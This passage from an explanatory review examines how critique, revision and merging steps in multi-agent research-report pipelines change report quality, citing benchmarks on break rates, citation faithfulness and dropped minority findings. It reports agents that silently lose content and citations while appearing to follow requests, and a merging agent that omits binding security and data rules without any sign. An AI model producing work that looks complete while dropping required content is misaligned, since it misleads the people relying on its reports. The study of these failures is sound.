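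Microsoft averaged five runs per question. In DRACO's own protocol, the five runs are repeated gradings of one report. If Microsoft did the same, averaging reduces the effect of inconsistent grading on the score, but not the effect of chance differences between drafts.

### What DRACO's accuracy score counts

About half of DRACO's criteria concern facts, and most of these reward a report for including expected facts. Of the 20.5 factual criteria in an average task, 20.1 describe something the report should state and 0.4 describe an error it should avoid. The factual score therefore mostly measures coverage, and a report can score well despite containing false statements that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate.

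If all criteria had equal weight, a gain of 2.58 points would equal about half an extra expected fact per report. gauravanand may be right that the gain came from the reviewer challenging weak claims, but the score would also rise if the reviewer only added missing facts.

### Reviewing for clarity and layout

Some reviewers judge only a report's presentation, not its facts. *MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a market-research system tested on Amazon's order data. One agent queries the database, a writer turns the results into a report, and a reviewer scores the report from 1 to 10 for clarity and for layout. The writer revises the report until both scores reach 10 or it has written four versions. All the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

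Across 20 reports, average scores began at about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout and reached 10 within four versions. Koshkin and colleagues suspected that the reviewer might simply expect later versions to be better. *ScientistCrew* cites earlier research in which repeated self-critique raised the critic's scores although the text got no better. In a further test, a model compared two versions of each report without knowing which came later and still preferred the later ones.

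The reviews improved the content in one respect. They led the writer to restore important findings that first drafts had often left out, which it could do because it kept the whole research history. But when the reviewer asked for a larger figure, the writer sometimes raised the image's resolution instead. The reviewer also sometimes attributed a figure to the wrong section.

The reviewer sees images of the finished pages but not the data, so it can't tell whether a sales figure is correct. Koshkin and colleagues didn't measure accuracy before and after the reviews, but they found that two people's overall ratings of the 20 final reports correlated at about 0.6 with the model's comparisons. This suggests that the model ranks different reports somewhat as people do, though people may rate a report highly without checking its numbers.

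### Editing one section at a time

A writer that regenerates the whole report can change any sentence in it. The system described in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, limits this by dividing the editing. Separate research agents write the sections. A global editor then reads the full draft for repetition and conflicts and sends instructions to local editors, each of which rewrites only its own section.

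The effect on scores was small. Meituan's team compared finished reports with the exact drafts saved before editing, on selected questions from two benchmarks. The average was 63.9 with editing and 63.3 without it. The team then tested a stronger editor with excerpts from the sources and instructions to check facts, and ran it for up to three rounds:

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability, where 50 means equal to the draft |
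|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.9 | 85.9 | – |
| Ordinary editor, one round | 56.0 | 85.7 | 50.0 |
| Stronger editor, one round | 55.2 | 85.2 | 50.4 |
| Stronger editor, two rounds | 55.7 | 86.9 | 53.3 |
| Stronger editor, three rounds | 58.4 | 86.0 | 54.0 |

Three rounds of review and revision raised the rubric score on DeepResearchBench II by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.8) and left the ResearchRubrics score unchanged. The judge found the unedited drafts more readable on DeepResearchBench II but the edited reports more readable on ResearchRubrics, a difference hidden by the readability average. Meituan's team added questions after seeing the first results and calls the experiment exploratory, so the gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

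The individual edits are more informative than the averages. In one report, a table said a study of online learning covered the "Arab Region" and had 3,348 participants. The editor changed this to Jordan, with 280 students and 50 staff, which matched the report's detailed discussion. In a report on universal basic income, editing made the sections on pilot schemes clearer but weakened the attribution of their figures, and the score fell by 1.25 points. In a third report, on a metalworking process, the judge gave new credit mostly for facts that were already in the draft.

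Even a local edit can remove limits on a claim. One draft reported that a standard measure of market risk did not explain average returns on American shares from 1963 to 1990 "when used alone". The edited passage dropped the dates and those three words. It referred readers to section "S1.5" for details, but that number no longer appeared in the final report's headings.

LongCat also has a skeptic that reviews the research plan before any agent writes a section, and Meituan's team tested the system with and without it. Merging three plans into one raised the final report's score on ResearchRubrics from 81.7 to 85.1. When the skeptic looked for missing questions and another agent added them, the plan's coverage of the rubric rose from 60.5% to 63.1%, but the report's score fell to 84.3. A second round of criticism raised it to 84.9.

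One case suggests why improving the plan might not improve the report. For a review of AI and the labour market, the critic flagged that the plan omitted a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, and the final report included it. But two other studies that the rubric required were missing from both the plan and the report, which scored 11 out of 100.

### What a revision loses

Mr Dre, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues that defines the break rate, gives a much worse picture of revision. It tests five research agents: OpenAI's Deep Research with o4-mini, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research with GPT-4.1-mini, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. The agents wrote reports on 266 questions and revised each one after three kinds of feedback, in separate trials:

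- Content feedback asked for one rubric point that the draft had missed or only partly covered, in the words an ordinary user might choose.
- Format feedback asked for a change such as a glossary or more subheadings.
- Self-reflection feedback was a single sentence: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The agents were obedient. They made over 90% of the requested changes in every case except one, Perplexity's agent with format feedback, which managed 85.5%. But the revisions also damaged points that the drafts had covered. These are averages across the three sets of questions, with the change in coverage in percentage points:

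| Agent | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection | Coverage change, content | Coverage change, format | Coverage change, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | −5.9 | −3.2 | −2.1 |
| Perplexity | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | −10.1 | −14.5 | −5.9 |
| LangChain | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | −8.5 | −6.4 | +3.6 |
| Tongyi | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | −5.0 | −7.4 | −0.3 |
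| DR Tulu | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |

Break rates averaged 31% after content feedback, 21% after format feedback and 13% after self-reflection. Four of the five agents covered less of the rubric after a user pointed out something missing.

The 31% break rate includes points that were only partly lost. If every broken point had disappeared completely, coverage would have fallen by about 19 percentage points after content feedback. It fell by about 6, so either many losses must have been partial or the agents made up for them by covering other points. Judge error is probably not the main cause of the recorded breaks, because two of the paper's authors checked 30 broken points in both versions of the reports and agreed with the judge about 96% of the time.

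A harmless request can lead an agent to remove content. In one example, a user asked for more variety in sentence length in an article about the software company Palantir. The agent wrote shorter, livelier sentences but dropped a whole paragraph. It also changed the substance, replacing a statement that the software helped analysts find patterns with a description of it as "a digital Sherlock Holmes that spotted threats humans missed".

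Further rounds didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 75 questions, the agents revised their reports three times in response to content feedback. Some improved gradually, but in the final version they were still 9 to 26 percentage points below the coverage they would have reached by making every requested change and breaking nothing. They also undid their own corrections. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests in its first revision, but its final version satisfied only 66% of the requests from all three rounds.

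Coverage rose and break rates fell as the number of missing points requested in one message increased. This suggests that the skeptic in a report pipeline should deliver its objections together in one list.

### Citations after revision

Citation faithfulness fell in nearly every combination of agent, feedback and question set. After content feedback, it dropped by an average of about 5 points for DR Tulu, 7 for LangChain's agent, 15 for OpenAI's and 20 for Perplexity's. Chen and colleagues left out Tongyi's agent because it isn't trained to cite sources.

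The causes differed between agents. After self-reflection, 68% of the reports from Perplexity's agent had no citations. OpenAI's agent kept most of its claims after content feedback, but the number supported by a cited source fell from about 21 per report to 11. In one revised report on the AI company DeepSeek, the list of sources shrank from 34 to 20 and the in-text citations disappeared, so a reader could no longer tell which source supported which claim.

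With self-reflection, LangChain's agent raised its coverage by 3.6 points. The revised reports had about 11 more claims each, but fewer than two more supported claims. Measuring only coverage would make this look like an improvement, despite the increase in unsupported claims.

### A separate reviser and a stronger model

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the 75 questions. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a detailed plan of edits and told the research agent to change nothing else. In the other, a separate model, Qwen3-30B with a search tool, did the revising. The results after content feedback were:

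| Original agent | Method | Break rate | Coverage change | Citation faithfulness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary revision | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Ordinary revision | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 |

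Both remedies cut the break rate and turned OpenAI's loss of coverage into a gain. The separate reviser was best for coverage but worst for citations. Chen and colleagues don't establish why, but a plausible reason is that the reviser had not done the original research, so it could keep a sentence intact without information about which source the sentence depended on. If so, a leader that rewrites a report needs both the draft and the evidence behind it.

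Most of these agents ran on 2025 models, and not the strongest ones. Chen and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Deep Research with o3 instead of o4-mini, but at $5 to $8 per report they could afford only ten questions. Its break rate was 19.1% after content feedback, 8.4% after format feedback and 4.6% after self-reflection. Coverage fell by 11.3 points after content feedback, and citation faithfulness fell in all three conditions, by 4.6 to 21.7 points. The lower break rates are encouraging, but ten questions are too few to establish an improvement.

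Mr Dre did not test an adversarial skeptic. Its content and format feedback imitated a user, and no agent searched the draft for false claims. The nearest condition is self-reflection, where the agent that wrote the report has to find the faults itself. The content feedback was also more reliable than a skeptic's would be, because it came from the rubric that Chen and colleagues used for scoring. A real skeptic doesn't have the rubric and would sometimes object to correct claims. The high break rates therefore come from revising in response to valid requests, and they don't include any damage from bad objections.

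### Why review helps in some tests and not in others

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) helps explain the disagreement because it used DRACO tasks, as Microsoft did, and recorded gains and losses separately, as Chen and colleagues did. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues ran LangChain's agent with three models on 50 tasks. In one condition, the agent reflected on its report and revised it without outside feedback. In the other, a model that had seen the rubric results gave the agent two or three themes that needed better research. The agent had to find the evidence itself, and then received a second round of guidance.

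The break-even formula for repair and harm also works for rubric criteria, if $r$ is the share of unmet criteria that the revision satisfies and $h$ the share of met criteria that it loses. Applied to the results, it gives:

| Revision | Model | Criteria met before | Unmet criteria gained | Met criteria lost | Break-even | Criteria met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 15% | 13% | 54% | 49% |
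| Self-reflection | GPT-4.1 | 52% | 16% | 15% | 51% | 52% |
| Self-reflection | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 26% | 16% | 62% | 64% |
| Guided, first round | GPT-4.1-mini | 46% | 35% | 15% | 71% | 60% |
| Guided, first round | GPT-4.1 | 52% | 37% | 17% | 69% | 62% |
| Guided, first round | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 40% | 13% | 75% | 71% |
| Guided, second round | GPT-4.1-mini | 60% | 27% | 19% | 60% | 61% |
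| Guided, second round | GPT-4.1 | 62% | 27% | 24% | 54% | 59% |
| Guided, second round | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 32% | 9% | 78% | 75% |

Under self-reflection, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash started very close to the scores at which gains and losses cancel out, so revision changed whether their reports met many of the criteria but barely changed the totals. Good guidance greatly increased the gains and left the losses about the same. In the second round, GPT-4.1 started with a better report, made fewer improvements and lost nearly a quarter of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the three models, kept improving because it lost only 9%.

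Guidance from a model that has seen the rubric results is probably better than anything a skeptic could offer. The gains of 8 to 15 points in DRACO's weighted score after the first round are therefore closer to an upper limit for review than to a typical result. The first guided revision satisfied 59 to 64% of the unmet criteria on breadth and depth, but only 28 to 33% of those on facts. Self-reflection reduced the number of factual criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Flash met. Microsoft's largest gain was also in breadth, and reviewers may generally be better at broadening a report than at making it more factually accurate.

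The breadth of the feedback also matters. LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini took part in both studies, and self-reflection helped it slightly in each. Yet it lost 8.5 points of coverage when Chen and colleagues asked for one missing point, and its DRACO score rose by 15 points when Sabharwal and colleagues guided it towards several gaps. The agent rewrites the whole report each time, so it risks all the existing content whether it has one improvement to make or ten. With a single request, the likely gain is too small to pay for that risk. (The two studies score partial coverage differently, so the exact figures aren't comparable.)

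Microsoft's result is compatible with all this. Suppose a draft meets 20 of 39 equally weighted DRACO criteria, and the reviewer's changes make it meet four more but fail three it had met. The score rises by 2.6 points, the same as if the changes had added one criterion and lost none. Microsoft published no break rate for Critique, so we can't tell how many criteria its changes lost. Nor did Microsoft publish a check of every citation like the one in Mr Dre. Critique could have raised the DRACO score while making some claims harder to verify.

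### Newer models

Tests from 2026 only partly support the expectation that stronger models will follow instructions more precisely and damage less of a report. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, ranging from computer code to music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. A constant rate would be about 1.4% per interaction, but the damage came in rare, severe errors. A report that goes through one or two reviews would probably be damaged much less, and the experiment had no skeptic.

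Rewriting a long text in one go still seemed risky in late 2026. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study published in November, required rewriting scientific papers without changing their claims. None of the 28 whole-paper rewrites in the pilot passed the checks. Some changed hedges, and some confused what a project intended with what it had achieved. The researchers switched to editing paragraph by paragraph. People later inspected 79 of the edited texts that had passed the automatic checks and judged all of them valid. The checks are strict and make mistakes, but the result supports LongCat's choice of local edits.

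*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes the setup closest to the skeptic-and-author pipeline. An AI system wrote five scientific papers, and a reviewer agent reran each analysis before criticising the draft. The reviewer was able to reproduce the numbers in all five papers. Its main objections were about interpretation, where skeptics in other tests have been weakest. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another presented an improvement as meaningful even though control runs with scrambled data had produced equally large changes.

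The author accepted 29 of the 40 objections in full and the other 11 in part. That could mean every objection was at least partly right, or that the author would have accepted any objection. The reviewer didn't examine the final versions, so we can't tell which explanation is correct or calculate a break rate. A second review comparing the five final papers with their first drafts would have made both possible.

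## How the final synthesis drops minority findings

A leader that merges several drafts has to leave some points out, and it usually has no independent way of knowing which ones matter. It can easily judge a point's importance by how many drafts mention it instead. In the water-filter example, both drafting agents might cover market growth while only one finds the proposed ban on the resin, so the ban looks easier to cut.

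Suppose three agents each write a draft with 40 points. Twenty points appear in all three drafts, 15 appear in two and 30 appear in only one, which makes 65 different points. If the final report has room for 40 and the leader ranks points by how many drafts mention them, the report includes all 35 repeated points and only 5 of the 30 minority findings.

If three agents search separately and all report that the largest rival has 30% of sales, the figure is more likely to be right than if only one reports it. But repetition also depends on how easy a fact is to find. Suppose each of the three agents has a one-in-three chance of finding the proposed ban. The chance that exactly one finds it is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (\tfrac{2}{3})^2$, or 44%, and the chance that two or three find it is only 26%. So when the ban appears in the drafts, it is a minority finding 63% of the time. Its absence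 from the other drafts is weak evidence against it, because the agents that wrote them may never have come across the subject.

### Two prompts for the leader

The leader's instructions can make minority findings more likely to be dropped. Agora, a system in which several models answer questions about images, prompts its aggregator to give one unified answer (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?*). MAVEN, a question-answering system with its own skeptic, has a prompt that puts more emphasis on differences between drafts (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *MAVEN*). Both papers include the full prompts.

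| What the leader finds | Agora's prompt | MAVEN's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts contradict each other | Resolve the contradiction logically | State the contradiction objectively or choose the side with stronger evidence |
| A point appears in only one draft | No specific instruction, though the leader should preserve "quality opinions" | Identify the point and keep it if it is valuable |
| Different experts hold different views | Combine them into a single response without mentioning individual experts | Identify the differences in viewpoint |
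| Something seems to be missing | Add its own insight if needed | No specific instruction |

Suppose one draft gives the rival's market share as 30% and another gives 22%. With Agora's prompt, the leader would probably report only one number, and readers wouldn't learn that the sources differ. With MAVEN's prompt, it could report both, or choose 30% because that source is newer. The second draft also omits the resin ban. This isn't a contradiction the leader can resolve, and only MAVEN's prompt includes an instruction to look for points that a draft leaves out.

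Zhang and colleagues describe a failure that fits this concern. The question was about two square sliders, both labelled "A", in drawings of inclined planes. One expert agent thought they looked similar in size. A second noted that the drawings were schematic, and a third correctly pointed out that nothing in the picture or its text confirmed they were equal in size. The final answer was that the sliders were the same size.

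A single case can't show that the prompt caused the error, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to weak spatial reasoning and the system's failure to use its own uncertainty scores to qualify the answer. Still, telling the leader to resolve contradictions and not mention the experts does little to encourage it to report an expert's doubts. In another failure, the final answer gave a boiling point for the ammonia in a picture, although neither the image nor its labels included one. The number was roughly right, but a leader that adds facts this way can also add wrong ones, and no expert will have checked them.

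MAVEN's prompt is better for minority findings, but it still specifies a "consensus draft" and lets the leader alone decide which unique points are valuable. MAVEN also merges its drafts before the skeptic's review, so the skeptic reads only the merged text. A judge agent later revises that text using the plan and a report on the skeptic's questions. If the merger drops the resin ban, neither the skeptic nor the judge has the original drafts, so they could restore the ban only by thinking of it themselves.

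The MAVEN experiments don't show how much the wording helps, because Yao and colleagues removed whole components, such as the multiple drafts or the repeated rounds of review. Writing a single draft instead of several lowered one rating of the explanations from 92.9 to 90.3 out of 100 on a set of science questions. This suggests some value in having several drafts to merge, but it doesn't compare ways of merging them.

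### Tracing facts through a network of agents

Researchers can find out where information disappears by marking a fact and following it from agent to agent. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, May 2026) uses this method. The benchmark contains 900 tasks in software engineering, software operations and data engineering, 232 of which measure whether information survives. The rest mostly test other failures, such as breaking a rule under peer pressure or spreading a false belief.

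The researchers give the first agent an important fact or rule with a unique label, such as "DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5", which the other agents should copy exactly. A program then searches every agent's output for the label. The score is the depth the label reached divided by the depth of the network:

$$\text{Durability} = \frac{\text{deepest layer where the label appears}}{\text{deepest layer in the network}}.$$

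If a network has layers 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the label gets no further than layer 2, the score is 67%.

The networks come in several shapes. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a branching tree, one agent's output goes to several others. In a converging network, several agents send their outputs to one agent that merges them, as in a report pipeline with two or more drafting agents. These are the average scores, with the share of converging tasks in which the label reached the last layer:

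| Model | Chain | Branching tree | Converging network | Label reached the end of a converging network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.9% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 20 of 45 tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 26 of 45 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 35 of 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 20.7% | 9 of 45 |

Converging networks did worst with all four models. They also did worse than chains at single steps. When one agent's output contained the label, the next agent dropped it 3 to 40% of the time in a chain and 16 to 65% of the time in a converging network, depending on the model. The rate in converging networks ranged from 1.6 times the rate in chains for Llama to 5 times for Qwen.

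Mazumder and colleagues report that the network's shape explained 7% of the variance in scores for Qwen, 15% for Gemini, 23% for GPT-4.1 mini and 40% for Llama. Replacing each task's score with the average for its network shape would preserve that share of the variation between tasks. Merging accounts for only part of these percentages, because the calculation also includes networks in which every agent reads every other agent directly. Labels survived 100% of the time in those networks, since no agent had to pass them on.

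The comparison between chains and converging networks is somewhat less certain than the averages suggest. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 26-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Each task was also written for one shape, so the researchers didn't run the same task in both. But the gap went the same way in all four models, and also at single steps in each model, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

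Qwen preserved the label through the end of a converging network almost four times as often as Llama, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But even Qwen lost the label in 10 of 45 tasks, and it would be risky to assume that a newer model loses nothing. The table therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that a better model is no substitute for a better network.

### A rule that disappeared during merging

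In one task, three agents sent their work to a fourth, which had to write a plan for a data system. The first agent's output contained the label "DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS", which stood for a policy requiring the company to keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with coded values. The other two agents did not pass on this policy.

The fourth agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, wrote a plan that covered how the data would arrive, which cloud services to use and how heavily to load the processors. The plan didn't mention the 97 days or the coded values. Anyone who read only the plan would have seen a complete answer to the request and no sign that a rule was missing.

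In a second task, one of two agents said that all software images must come from an approved private registry, and called this a "Critical Security Constraint." The merging agent wrote a complete deployment file but still left the rule out.

Across the four models, labels failed to reach the end of converging networks in 90 runs. In 47 of them, the merging agent received the label in at least one input but left it out of its output. In 22, the label never reached the merging agent, almost always because the first agent had not repeated it in any message. In the remaining 21, the merging agent kept the label but a later agent dropped it. Merging caused the most failures, but fixing only that step would leave nearly half of them.

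The count of 47 may include some rules that survived in different words. The researchers found none of the label's words in any of the 47 outputs, which they take as proof that the agents had not paraphrased it. But an agent could write "keep the raw data for 97 days" without using any of the words the check looks for. In the two cases above, the rule itself was also missing.

The benchmark covers only software work, and all four models are small. Its tasks also differ from report writing, where a leader may be right to cut a minor fact, because the agents had no good reason to drop a binding rule. Mazumder and colleagues did not measure whether losing a label made the final work fail.

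### Correct minorities in medical teams

Medical questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a view the leader dropped was right. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases in which teams of agents answered medical questions, half of them about images. The study covered six team designs and models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. An auditor model read the agents' messages at fixed points and recorded ten kinds of failure.

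One failure is the suppression of a correct minority, in which at least one agent initially gives the right answer but the leader or final decision-maker keeps a wrong majority answer. In one case, a radiology agent noticed that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal and the leader accepted their reading.

The auditor found this failure in 5.11% of all cases. The total includes cases in which every agent was right and there was nothing to suppress. If a correct minority appeared in 10% of cases, for example, the teams would have suppressed the correct finding in about half of those. For someone designing a leader, the rate of suppression among cases with a correct minority is more useful.

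Suppression became more common in later rounds, rising from about 3.8% of syntheses and decisions in the first round to 17 to 19% in the second and third. Several of the teams stop as soon as they agree, so the later rounds contain mostly cases on which the agents still disagree. The increase may simply be because these cases have more minority views to suppress, though extra discussion may also have worn down the dissenters.

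Medical experts checked 200 of the auditor's positive verdicts across the ten failures and rejected 48. They also checked 200 negative verdicts and found 6 missed failures. When a failure is rare, negative verdicts far outnumber positive ones, so even a small share of misses can matter as much as the false alarms. The true rate of suppression could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 5%.

Leaders sometimes chose a minority view for a bad reason. Zhu and colleagues found what they call authority bias in 28.76% of cases, where the final answer relied on an agent's title instead of the evidence. When a team discussed a pelvic scan, two specialists held to answer A in the second round, but the leader chose B because the agent titled radiologist preferred it. If a report pipeline calls its skeptic a "senior risk expert", the leader may keep more of its objections, including the wrong ones.

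The synthesis can also miss a dispute between agents who give the same answer. In another case, three specialists all chose answer E but used incompatible rules for classifying a cancer's spread to the lymph nodes. The leader described the conflict as a difference in terminology. The auditor found this kind of neglected contradiction in 5.48% of cases. In the water-filter report, two drafts might both advise the firm to enter Portugal, one citing expected fast growth and the other the expected exit of the largest rival. If a leader merges them into a recommendation that "all analyses support", readers won't see that each draft's advice depends on something the other did not find.

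Unanimous error is a different failure, because the leader has no correct view left to preserve. In one case, which used an image from a pathology collection, an agent initially chose the right answer but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the whole team eventually agreed on a wrong answer. Faithfully reporting every agent's final view would not have corrected the error, which required looking at the image again.

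Better merging can keep a correct minority finding from the drafts, but only new evidence or a fresh look at the sources can correct an error that every draft contains. A pipeline that displays dissent prominently may make a shared error more convincing, since a reader who sees no dissent will assume that the agents checked one another's work.

### Drafts that become alike before the leader reads them

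Minority findings can also disappear before the synthesis, when the drafting agents read one another's work. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) studied this with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems, such as finding a short route between 50 cities. A program scored each solution, so the results don't depend on a judge model's ratings.

Different models were best at different problems. After the agents read one another's complete solutions, however, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, or by about 27%. Ann and colleagues call the resulting loss an interaction tax. They measured it by comparing each method with agents that worked independently, on a scale where solutions score from 0 to 1:

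| Method | Effect with copies of one model | Effect with different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise one solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| Solver, reviewer and refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, then synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Copies of one model started with similar solutions and gained a little from revising them together. When different models revised together, their solutions became more alike, which hurt the result more than the exchange helped. Different models gained only when they worked independently before their solutions were synthesized, and that gain was small (0.016).

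The synthesis step in that experiment merged very little. On five of seven problems, the leader copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time. When the task was to design a drug-like molecule, the leader received three candidates with scores of 0.83, 0.69 and 0.55 and returned the first. Copying the best option is sensible when a program has scored them all. A leader with three research reports has no such scores, and copying the best report would discard any findings that appear only in the other two.

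Ann and colleagues also found that criticism helped when an agent could easily locate the fault. In one problem, agents had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. If a solution was too heavy, another agent could suggest removing something. Debating teams of different models produced a valid answer in all 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for copies of one model. In another problem, agents had to find a set of numbers in which no three were evenly spaced, and a violation was hard to spot among so many combinations. The mixed teams produced no valid answers in 10 runs, while copies of one model produced 6.

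These experiments had only five or ten runs per condition, and much of the measured benefit of using different models came from a single problem. Ann and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended writing. The effect could be stronger in reports, because an agent that reads a polished draft before starting its own search may adopt that draft's list of topics and never look for the regulation that the first agent missed.

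### Choosing one draft

If merging loses so much, the leader could instead choose the best draft and discard the rest. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, offer a simple model of when this improves on using a single model. Let $M$ be the average quality of the team's drafts and $O$ the average quality of the best draft on each question. If the leader has selection skill $s$, the expected quality of its choice is

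$$Q = sO + (1-s)M.$$

The paper defines $s$ as the share of the gap between an average draft and the best one that the leader captures. A leader that picks at random has $s = 0$, and one that always picks the best draft has $s = 1$. The equation follows directly from this definition. It measures how well a leader chooses but doesn't explain why some leaders choose well.

Suppose three models write drafts with average scores of 70, 64 and 58. The team average is 64. Different models do best on different questions, so the best of the three drafts scores 78 on average, which is higher than any one model's average. A firm that always used the best single model would get 70. To match it, the leader needs

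$$78s + 64(1-s) = 70, \qquad s^* = \frac{70-64}{78-64} \approx 0.43.$$

With a skill of 0.2, the chosen drafts average 66.8, and the firm would do better with the single model. With a skill of 0.6, they average 72.4. In general, if $\mu$ is the average quality of the best single model,

$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}.$$

Adding a weaker model lowers $M$, which makes the leader's job harder unless the new model sometimes writes the best draft. If the team average in the example fell to 60 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.56.

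The model also explains why choosing among drafts from copies of the same language model may not improve the result. If the drafts are all about equally good, $O$ and $M$ are nearly the same, and even a perfect leader has no clearly better draft to choose.

### Selection against synthesis on 42 tasks

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested selection and synthesis on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, science and summarising. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. In the selection condition, three judge models compared the answers and chose the best. In the synthesis condition, Claude Sonnet merged them into a new answer. The judges then compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus. A tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the judges liked the two equally.

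| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, Gemini and the weaker Claude Haiku, selection | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Three copies of Opus, selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Three strong models, the agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three strong models, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks according to the three original judges, but they had also selected the winning answers, so they were partly confirming their own choices. When two other models judged the results, the gap between selection and synthesis shrank from 63 percentage points to 30, though the order stayed nearly the same. Ties may explain some of the shrinkage, because they pull a win rate towards 0.5, and the new judges called 77% and 50% of their comparisons ties.

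A gap of 30 points is still large, but the experiment changed the writer as well as the method of combining answers. In the selection condition, the final text came straight from one of the strong models, while in the synthesis condition, Claude Sonnet, a lower-tier model than Claude Opus, rewrote everything. The judges may have disliked Sonnet's writing more than the merging. Having Claude Opus do the merging would have separated the two explanations.

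If the judges generally preferred Gemini's answers to those of Opus, a pipeline that always returned Gemini's answer would also beat the Opus baseline, without any skill at choosing between them. Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with the strongest single model on the team might give different numbers. The result for the team with Claude Haiku has the same problem, and it came from an analysis they had not planned.

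The experiment also measured only a judge model's preferences. No people rated the answers, and nobody checked whether their claims were true. A judge model may prefer one confident argument to a merged answer that reports two conflicting figures, even if the merged answer is more accurate.

Synthesis has done much better where researchers have scored it by correct answers. Yao and colleagues compared MAVEN with other methods on 300 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Mixture-of-Agents, in which one model merges the answers of several others, was the most accurate, with 93.7% right compared with 90% for MAVEN. And when Ann and colleagues compared synthesis with picking the highest-scoring proposal on three optimisation problems, the two did almost equally well. So synthesis doesn't always do as badly as it did in the 42 tasks.

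### When merging should still win

Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that a merged answer is about as good as an average draft, or worse. That is plausible when the drafts are rival solutions to one problem. If one draft advises the water-filter firm to sell through a distributor and another advises it to buy a local company, a plan to do a little of both may be worse than either.

Facts from different drafts can all go in the same report. Suppose three drafts share 20 facts and each has 10 that the others lack, for a total of 50. Choosing one draft keeps 30 facts and drops 20 minority findings. Merging all the shared facts and half of the unique ones keeps 35. In general, with $n$ drafts that each have the same number of unique facts, merging keeps more facts than choosing one draft if the leader keeps all the shared facts and more than $1/n$ of the unique ones, which is a third for three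 drafts.

A leader that merges drafts can lose many minority findings and still keep more than it would by choosing one draft, and this may be true even of small models. In the converging networks that Mazumder and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 mini kept the label at 67% of steps and Llama kept it at 35%. A leader that chose one of three drafts without regard to a particular minority finding would keep that finding a third of the time. The comparison is rough, because a marked rule is easier to notice than an ordinary sentence in a long report.

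Including more claims may also add errors. Claims that only one agent found have had less checking, so suppose 20% of them are wrong, compared with 5% of the shared ones. A single draft with 20 shared and 10 unique claims then has 27 right and 3 wrong, which makes it 90% accurate. A merged report with the 20 shared claims and all 30 unique ones has 43 right and 7 wrong, which makes it 86% accurate. The firm gets 16 more true claims and 4 more false ones. If the resin ban is among those 16, the merged report is probably better despite its lower accuracy.

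## How caveats disappear from the final wording

A finding can mislead the reader if the leader's final text states it more firmly than the evidence allows. In the water-filter report, the leader kept the household survey but left out that it covered only two cities.

### One sentence through three rewrites

Suppose the survey also asked about a particular price, and the result goes through three rewrites on its way to the executive summary:

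| Text | Wording | Lost at this step |
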